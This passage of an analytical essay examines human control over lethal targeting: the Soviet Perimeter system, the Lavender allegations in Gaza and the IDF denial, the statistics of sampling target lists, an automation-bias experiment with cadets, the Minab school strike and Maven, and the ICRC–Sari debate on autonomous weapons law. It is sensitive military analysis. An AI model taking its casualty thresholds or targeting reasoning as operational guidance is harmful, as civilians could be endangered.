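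By their account, Perimeter stayed dormant until someone switched it on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they found any, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the links had failed, the authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the article, says this left retaliation to a single man with a launch button.

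In the legend, a computer would have launched the missiles without human involvement. Khrushchev encouraged this sort of idea as early as 1959 by saying that Soviet rockets would fire automatically. RAND describes Perimeter as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That is compatible with Thompson's account, in which the leaders may be dead but an officer in a bunker still has to choose whether to launch. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* adds that few details are public, but that Perimeter seems very similar to an American system that people had to decide to use and that transmitted launch orders by rocket.

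The best evidence therefore suggests that a person took the final step, but it comes mainly from former insiders, who may not know how the system works today. According to Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?*, Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated Perimeter, and Russia says that a human is always in control.

If the insiders are right, Perimeter's conditions determine who has the right to decide whether to launch, whereas Patriot's criteria determined what the crew thought they were shooting at and left the right to shoot with the same people. The officer in Perimeter's bunker could refuse to launch, but would have very little to base that decision on except some sensor readings and the loss of contact with Moscow.

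RAND treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. Requiring several conditions at once reduces that risk. But the conditions are not independent, because leaders would switch the system on only in a crisis, when sabotage or conventional bombing might also cut communications. Thompson's sources argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. That is a serious argument for a rule set in advance, but no one knows whether a frightened leader would have waited.

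### Commitments on human control of nuclear launch

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Providence, an American magazine, points out that this was the only such promise in Pentagon policy, although officials often tell audiences that a similar one covers every weapon. Britain and France made a comparable commitment with the United States the same year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

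Russia's assurance about Perimeter also covers Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. These assurances are all political statements rather than treaties, and a later government can drop them. By contrast, a law North Korea passed in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided beforehand, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike.

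A promise to keep a human in the loop would rule out a fully automatic Perimeter, but not necessarily one with an officer in a bunker. It also would not rule out an officer who sees only a symbol on a screen, as the Patriot crew did in Kuwait. The American wording is stronger than most because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that execute it. Actions that inform the decision presumably include early warning of an attack, but the wording does not specify how much of that warning may come from software that nobody has time to check.

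## Human approval of machine-selected targets

Ordinary bombing can raise the same problem when software proposes the targets and a person has to approve each strike. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes American diplomats at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, who said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. Such an operator has the formal authority to refuse, but the outcome would be much the same without human approval.

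### The Lavender investigation

The most detailed allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, the Israeli program that reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham made the allegation in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

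By their account, the army needed the program because its policy had changed. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and analysts built a file on each one. After the attack, it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. Analysts could research a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior fighters whom Israel had not routinely tracked. Lavender learned from data on known militants and searched the rest of the population for people with similar features.

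About two weeks into the war, the officers say, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that about 90% of the selections were correct, and the army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. From then on, officers were to treat a name from Lavender more or less as an order, and they did not have to check the evidence behind it.

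An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he reviewed dozens of names a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. He only checked that the target was a man, for instance by listening to a voice, because the military wings have no women in their ranks. B. said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, a number B. described as the peak.

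The army also decided in advance how many civilians it would accept killing along with each junior militant. One officer gave the limit as 20 and another as 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, later fell to five, and then rose again. The officers say that for some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

If all this is accurate, the army had approved a rule to bomb the home of any man whose score was above the threshold, once he was inside, as long as the expected civilian deaths did not exceed a fixed limit. A person still approved every strike, but officers had already made the most important decisions when they accepted the sample result, chose the threshold and set the limit. Some of these officers were fairly junior. One told Abraham he had, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the program that tracked targets to their homes, because the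 number of attacks had dropped that day. Looking back, he thought it had been a serious decision.

Nearly all of this depends on unnamed sources, and some of it on only one or two. The sources also disagree about the timing. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, so it would have ended at about the time the others say the army approved Lavender's lists. The six were not all critics of the program, and B. said he trusted statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

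A recorded lecture supports one part of the investigation. Speaking at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and "determine the threshold", and that people make the final decisions.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these claims. In their full reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they describe Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups. They say that it is not a list of people they may attack, and that they use no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. They also deny having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their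 homes.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander, separate from the intelligence officers, then decides whether to strike. Staff must weigh each strike's expected military advantage against its expected harm to civilians, and the procedures do not allow strikes on a whole category of people without individual assessments. Analysts may not rely on Lavender alone to identify someone as a target. The IDF says the software makes analysts' work more precise and reduces the risk of error.

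Much of the IDF's denial concerns what the rules require, while the six officers described what people did. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rules. But the officers say that the army itself set limits on civilian casualties for a whole class of targets and dropped the requirement to examine the evidence, which the IDF denies. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the accounts partly compatible because in both, software gathers data for a first look, and the dispute is over how carefully anyone looked afterwards.

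The claim that the IDF use no AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, unless the lecturer meant a different system that the army did not use in this war. The longer statement includes no error rates or review times, though publishing them would be the easiest way to rebut the officers. As an analyst points out in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF give them access to the systems.

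In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a later Washington Post report and conclude that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide, including the 20-second figure, were probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the analysts may have been more careful than B. suggests, but the commanders' choice of threshold matters even more.

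### What a check of several hundred names establishes

The reported sample was large enough to answer the narrow question of what share of the people on the list belonged there. If analysts checked 400 names and found 360 correct, the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would be about three percentage points, where p is the share correct and n is the sample size. The true share would then probably be between 87% and 93%. Checking ten times as many names would only have narrowed this range to between 89% and 91%.

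On a list of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate means 3,700 wrongly marked, or between about 2,600 and 4,800 given the margin of error. The investigation does not establish how many of the marked people the army attacked, so these figures do not estimate how many it killed by mistake. The number wrongly marked is also uncertain. B. said that the size of the list "depends on where you set the bar", so the list that analysts sampled may not have been the list of 37,000.

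The result also depends on what the analysts counted as correct. Abraham's sources say the sample tested affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as a military wing. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said its training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". If the people checking the sample used the label just as loosely, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result. If, for example, 40 of the 360 were police or civil defence staff, only 80% of the sample would have been fighters. At that rate, about 7,400 of the 37,000 would not have been fighters.

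The check also covered names rather than the phones used to find people. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. An analyst who correctly confirms that a man belongs to Hamas may still not know who will be carrying his phone on the night of the attack.

The officers reported lowering the threshold on days when they had too few targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts sampled the list when the threshold was 80, and that officers later lowered it to 70:

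| | Score of 80 or more | Score of 70 to 79 | Whole list after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked | 20,000 | 17,000 | 37,000 |
| Militants | 18,000 | 8,500 | 26,500 |
| Others | 2,000 | 8,500 | 10,500 |
| Share correct | 90% | 50% | 72% |

The sample contained nobody from the middle column, because those people were not on the list when analysts drew it. Even a perfect check of all 20,000 original names would say nothing about the 17,000 new ones. If the score is any good, the new names will include a larger share of mistakes than the old ones, but only a new sample can show how much larger. (Raising the threshold is less of a problem. Everyone left on the list was also on the old one, so staff can recount the sampled names above the new threshold.)

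B.'s account suggests that something like this happened. He said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine started flagging civil defence personnel and police officers.

### What a quick review adds

A review improves a target list only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a correct name than a wrong one. A reviewer who rejects a third of the names at random will look strict in the records, but the share of wrong names on the list will, on average, stay the same.

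The reported check for men comes close to this. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 names are wrong, and five of those 100 are women. Removing the five women raises the share of correct names from 90% to 90.5%. A reviewer who approved 90% of the correct names and 20% of the wrong ones would raise it to about 98%.

At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. A more serious review therefore seems to have been possible, though it would have slowed the bombing. An officer who defended the practice told Abraham that there is no time in war to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. An army could make that choice, but whoever approved the use of the lists made the decision to accept the margin of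 error, and an analyst who then checks for a male voice cannot revisit it.

The fixed limit on civilian deaths makes misidentification more dangerous. An officer who accepts up to 15 civilian deaths to kill a militant assumes there is a militant in the house. When Lavender has marked the wrong man, the same limit allows a strike that kills 15 of his relatives and neighbours and has no military value.

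### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The officers in Abraham's investigation were describing instructions, but people may also approve bad recommendations without being told to, because they trust a machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement.

Kahn and colleagues looked for both among cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets took part in an online experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

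Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In each round they first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

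The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate the bias. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

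Bad advice changed the public's answers in fewer than one round in five, and the cadets' in about one in twelve. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. Even so, the results are evidence against the view that people in the loop will approve whatever a machine recommends.

The reported rates of algorithm aversion are much higher, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers counted rounds in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, apparently including rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, cadets did not switch in 229 of roughly 258, or almost 90%. Cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so they probably agreed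 with the AI from the start in most of those 229 rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer, rather than distrust of the AI, could explain why people did not switch.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it because the two groups did the experiment three years apart and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with.

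A reviewer who sensibly trusts well-tested software will check it less. B. said his colleagues checked Lavender's results at first but stopped once it was mostly getting them right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

The conditions at West Point also favoured independent judgement. Cadets could see the picture and had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. B. reportedly saw the machine's answer first and could check it only against a voice. An army could encourage independent judgement by asking analysts to assess a file before they see its score. This would take more time, and it would work only if the file contained enough evidence for them to reach a view.

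A commander also has reason to worry about aversion. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them correct, and approve only 20% of the wrong ones but also reject a third of the correct ones. They would approve 600 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. The approved list would be 97% correct, but the reviewers would have rejected 300 real targets. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes attack as a case in which a crew rejected correct information from Aegis. This example is debatable because the crew seem to have misread or forgotten the data rather than distrusted the system.

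Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require people to trust software more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior officers, not with any individual's bias. The officers in Abraham's investigation describe something close to this, but an experiment on individual cadets cannot test it. The cadet experiment also did not test whether people overlook a danger that the software fails to flag.

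### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, the Associated Press (2026) reports. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

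American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also picked out the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to carry out the attack.

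Accounts differ on how far the software chose targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Both accounts could be right if staff still had to turn each point of interest into a target.

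The total of 1,000 targets in 24 hours does not by itself show that anyone rushed the check of the school. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each, and planners may have examined many of the sites long before the war.

The campaign's reliance on Maven also proves little about the strike on the school. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece on the website Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them. If so, Maven probably supported the strike on the school, but it also supported nearly all the strikes that hit their intended targets.

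Most published evidence about the cause points to old information. Less than two weeks after the strike, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited unnamed sources who thought the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Planners reportedly believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but staff missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share data. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three unnamed sources told CNN in July that officials had bypassed repeated warnings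 to recheck old target information.

Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. Critics of the campaign blamed mistaken strikes on over-reliance on AI. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told the news site Semafor that people had overlooked clear signs of a school. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, but the Pentagon has not published their conclusion.

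The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official later said that the findings reached U.S. Central Command in April and that the military then needed more time because the failures went back years. By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, and Newsweek reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November.

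Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was emphasising the protection of civilians.

Reports on the Minab attack describe an outdated record rather than a misread image. Software might have moved that record up the target list, or helped staff work so fast that nobody checked it again. It might instead have mistaken the school for a military building in an image. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and at below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures may have no bearing on the attack if the error came from the old record. To establish whether and how software contributed, investigators would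 need to know which system or person put the site on the list, and how long the reviewers had to check it.

The missed note might even support using more software, because a program that connected the analyst's observation to the target record could have warned whoever approved the strike.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the strike. He may well be right, but that person may have read the file carefully and seen an entry for a naval base, with no sign that anyone had doubted it except perhaps the date it was last checked.

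## Whether legal judgements can be made before a target is known

Whoever approved the strike in Minab had a particular building to check, but an officer who sends a Harpy to search for radars has no particular target to check, because the weapon has not found one yet. The law of war requires attackers to make several judgements about a target before they strike it. Lawyers disagree about whether people can make these judgements at launch, whether a machine may make some of them later, and whether a weapon that finds its own targets can be lawful.

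### What an attacker has to judge

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature, so it usually passes this test wherever it is. A hotel passes only while troops are staying there, and a civilian lorry only while soldiers are using it. People can change status within seconds. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, gains protection at once, while civilians lose theirs only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.

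Even if a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it when the civilian harm that the attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so somebody has to weigh the two in each case.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, makes checking the target a separate duty. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and that no other rule of the Protocol protects them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the duty also exists in customary law. Under the British military manual, the duty can bind anyone with some discretion in how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier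 who opens fire on their own initiative.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military needs. The states that negotiated the Protocol considered a stricter duty to "ensure" that every target was military, but rejected it as unrealistic. An attacker who does everything feasible and is still mistaken has therefore not broken this rule. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required should depend on what the attacker stands to gain and on the consequences of a mistake.

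The duty continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, staff must keep reassessing a target using current intelligence, even after it is on an approved target list. Reassessment should catch mistakes such as an old entry for a naval base that nobody has rechecked.

### Judging every possible strike at activation

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, takes a strict view but still considers some autonomous weapons lawful. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups can act only through people, so people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Because nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, people must make their legal assessments by the time they activate it. They do not know what the weapon will strike, so they have to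 assess every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. They must also allow for any relevant changes they can reasonably foresee.

An officer can be sure that every member of a group is a military objective without knowing which one the weapon will find. If the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, any vessel that the weapon attacks there will be a military objective. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible, but only if people keep the range of outcomes very narrow, so it proposes limits on targets, areas and duration.

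Some of the ICRC's examples show when legal judgements can be made in advance and when they can't. A weapon that recognises the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to react to a merchant ship. But a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers might well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. If users activate a weapon against troop carriers where they can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate and so unlawful.

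The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which people could lawfully use autonomous weapons against human beings. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases. States also disagree about whether a white flag is a sign of surrender, as Belgium and France hold, or a request to negotiate, as Canada and the United States hold.

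The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out "technical tasks", provided that people judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. It also argues that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, rather than when it selects a target. It cites as precedent a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules for attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. The comparison helps the ICRC because the law allows armies to lay anti-vehicle mines even though nobody can inspect the vehicle that will set one off.

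Commanders also cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by saying the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If they could feasibly have used a slower weapon that gave someone time to prevent civilian harm, the law may have required them to use it.

Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concludes from this that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own, so it wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. This fits awkwardly with the rest of its position, since a supervisor who calls off an attack because a bus has appeared is making a legal judgement after activation. The ICRC's position makes more sense if people must complete an assessment at activation and then revise it whenever they can.

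### Verification in four parts

Sari replies that the ICRC treats verification as a single judgement when it has four parts. Attackers gather information about a possible target and assess how reliable that information is. They then characterise the target legally, which means deciding whether the facts make it a military objective. Finally, they confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they have assessed. Sari calls this last part "individuation". The ammunition depot from NATO's targeting cycle and a radar found by a Harpy show how the work can be divided:

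| Part of verification | Ammunition depot | Radar found by a Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Analysts collect images and reports about the depot | The weapon detects a signal in its search area |
| Assessing reliability | Other staff check that the intelligence is accurate and current | The weapon compares the signal with its library, using a level of certainty that people have set |
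| Legal characterisation | Reviewers decide that this depot is a military objective | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives |
| Confirming the individual target | The crew identifies the depot before striking | The weapon treats a particular emitter as one of those radars |

Sari argues that the duty applies to particular people and objects, since Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". An officer may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds the same approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo. His defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this and looked at the people attacked in each incident.

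When the weapon is activated, there is no particular object to confirm, so in Sari's view nobody can complete the verification at that point. If only people may make the legal judgements, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion because of their argument about discretion, but the ICRC does not. Sari thinks the ICRC must therefore give up its claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

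Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that prevents this. The article is addressed to those who plan or decide on an attack but does not specify what tools they may use. Under another rule of the Protocol, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person, or an object normally used for civilian purposes, is civilian. Sari thinks a machine can apply this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match is too low.

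Sari limits what commanders may delegate. If a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. But if the check would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, he would let a machine carry out all four parts, provided it verified targets reliably enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

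The ICRC's answer is a good one for a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, because an officer who knows that every vessel there is a lawful target knows that whichever one the weapon finds will be lawful too. The Milošević judgment does not rule out this reasoning. It concerned Sarajevo, which was full of civilians, so the character of a zone could not show who was in it.

Sari's argument is much stronger when civilian lorries are in the area, because the officer then relies on the weapon to tell lorries from launchers. The ICRC could call this a technical task, but a mistake would kill a civilian driver. Sari reasonably asks where the technical part ends and the legal part begins.

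However, Sari's own approach also needs a person to judge beforehand that the weapon is reliable enough for the place where it will operate. This is close to the judgement the ICRC wants people to make at activation. The main practical difference is that the ICRC would keep the weapon away from the lorries, while Sari would let a sufficiently reliable weapon operate among them.

### Weighing harm around an unknown target

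Proportionality is harder to judge in advance than distinction. Even if every launcher in an area is a lawful target, the harm from attacking one depends on who is nearby. Suppose a weapon will attack one of twenty launchers, each equally likely. Nineteen stand in empty desert, and the other is next to a hostel where an explosion would kill 40 people. The average number of deaths per attack is 40/20, or two, which an officer might accept in order to destroy a missile launcher. But a pilot about to attack the launcher beside the hostel would have to weigh 40 deaths.

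The ICRC's approach does not allow the officer to rely on the average, because every possible strike must be proportionate. Sari objects to an advance calculation for a different reason. He argues that the proportionality rule compares the harm and advantage of attacking a specific military objective, so it does not apply until the weapon has chosen one.

The military advantage can also change after launch. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage just before an air raid, but a much smaller one if commanders have called off the raid. The ICRC accepts that attackers may judge the advantage of each strike in light of a larger attack, for example when several loitering weapons strike radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system. If the strikes are not related in this way, attackers must weigh each one's advantage separately.

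When several targets would give a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least. The imagined weapon that attacked the gun beside a farmhouse because it was nearest could put its users in breach of this rule. Sari argues that people cannot fully meet this duty in advance either, because it depends on which targets the weapon finds.

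### A search for launchers near a road

Sari sees three ways for commanders to meet the duties that arise after a weapon is activated. They can bring a person back into the process, automate the judgement, or program the weapon to break off the attack when civilians are at risk. Each option has different drawbacks.

Suppose a loitering weapon spends two hours searching a desert for mobile missile launchers. A road crosses the area, and one civilian vehicle a minute drives along it at 60 kilometres an hour. The explosion would endanger anyone within 50 metres. If a launcher parks at the roadside, each passing vehicle spends about six seconds within that distance, so at any moment there is roughly a 10% chance that one is too close. That vehicle might be a car with only a driver or a bus with 40 passengers.

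The officer can foresee at activation that such a vehicle might be near a launcher. Under the ICRC's approach, the officer would probably have to exclude the road from the search area, close it to traffic or choose another weapon. Excluding the road would protect the motorists, but the weapon could then not attack any launchers parked beside it.

The officer could instead have the weapon send pictures to an operator, who decides whether to attack. Sari warns that this will almost certainly slow the attack down. A one-minute check does little harm if a launcher needs ten minutes to prepare and fire, but it could come too late if the launcher is about to fire. The operator also needs a working video link and enough information about the battle to judge what destroying the launcher is worth.

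Even an operator who can see the target has to judge the attack in advance. If the weapon takes 20 seconds to dive, a bus now about 330 metres away may be beside the launcher when the weapon hits. The operator then has to judge 20 seconds ahead, rather than up to two hours.

If the officer automates the judgement, the weapon might count the civilians near a launcher and attack only if there are no more than three. But it might not be able to tell how many people are on a bus. Three may also be the wrong limit for some launchers. The deaths of three civilians might not be excessive if the launcher is about to fire at a city, but would be much harder to justify if it has run out of missiles and its army is retreating. The fixed limits that Abraham's sources described in Gaza have the same problem.

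Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. A more capable system might assess the scene better, but its camera would still not show how the wider battle was going. The system would need much of the information available at headquarters, and someone would have to decide whether to trust its judgement.

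The last option is to make the weapon break off if it detects people or civilian vehicles that would be within 50 metres at impact. This avoids the need to weigh their lives against destroying the launcher. In this example, the weapon would have to delay about one in ten roadside attacks until a vehicle had passed. But in a traffic jam or a village it might never attack, and Sari accepts that such a restriction would severely limit these weapons' usefulness. He also points out that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to people. For instance, a weapon that strikes a launcher at the roadside may damage the road.

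Breaking off also does not protect a civilian whom the weapon has mistaken for the target. Suppose 40 of the 120 vehicles that pass during the search are lorries, and the weapon wrongly matches 1% of lorries, like the program in the earlier motorway example. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it will mistake at least one lorry for a launcher is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or roughly 33%. It could then wait until no other vehicle was nearby and attack the lorry.

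A sensible solution would be for the weapon to avoid bystanders and for an operator to confirm that it has found a launcher. If there are several minutes to spare and the link works, the operator's check is feasible, so Article 57 would probably require it even on Sari's reading. The ICRC and Sari would disagree more sharply if the enemy jammed the link or the launcher was about to fire. The ICRC would still require a person to have established at activation that any such strike would be lawful, while Sari would allow the weapon to verify the target itself if it could do so well enough.

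### Legal assessment "by a human"

The diplomats in Geneva did not settle this question in their June 2026 draft. As Sari describes it, paragraph 12 says that human judgement and control are necessary for compliance with the law, but that this does not imply constant direct control. The appropriate level depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Paragraph 12A requires a responsible chain of command and control, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

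Sari thinks these paragraphs can be read in two ways. On the first reading, people and machines may divide the work in any way that ensures compliance with the law. A person must answer for the legal assessment but does not have to carry out every part of it. On the second, legal assessment is one of the tasks that must always be done by people. In the desert example, the first reading would let the weapon decide whether a vehicle was a launcher and whether it was safe to attack. The second would require a person to make the legal assessment, either before launch or over the video link.

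The drafting history gives some support to the more permissive reading. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* includes a question to delegations about whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair later moved the requirement from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This move makes it harder to argue that the paragraph merely restates an existing ban on delegation.

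The words "by a human", which were in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) and remained in the June draft, support the stricter reading. If they meant only that a person must be answerable, they would add little to paragraph 18 of the June draft, under which responsibility cannot pass to machines. But paragraph 12A concerns the "effects" of the weapon's functions, so it may require a person to assess what the weapon is likely to do rather than confirm each target. That would be close to the ICRC's position.

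The stricter reading would not necessarily ban weapons that lack human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the December draft required human judgement and control but did not make clear that weapons lacking them should be prohibited.

At the session that ended on 4 September 2026, delegates returned to the corresponding provision, apparently paragraph 36, and discussed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Israel supported the change because the old wording could suggest continuous human control. It argued that people might also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be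 able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

In another UN transcript from the session, Pakistan's delegate said the proposed paragraph 36 would require people to determine, from a system's anticipated effects, that its use will comply with the law. People would make the legal judgement, but they could make it before the weapon finds a target. The delegate added that they can make this judgement only if they can predict how the system will behave. In the desert, the officer would need to know how often the weapon mistakes lorries for launchers on that kind of road.

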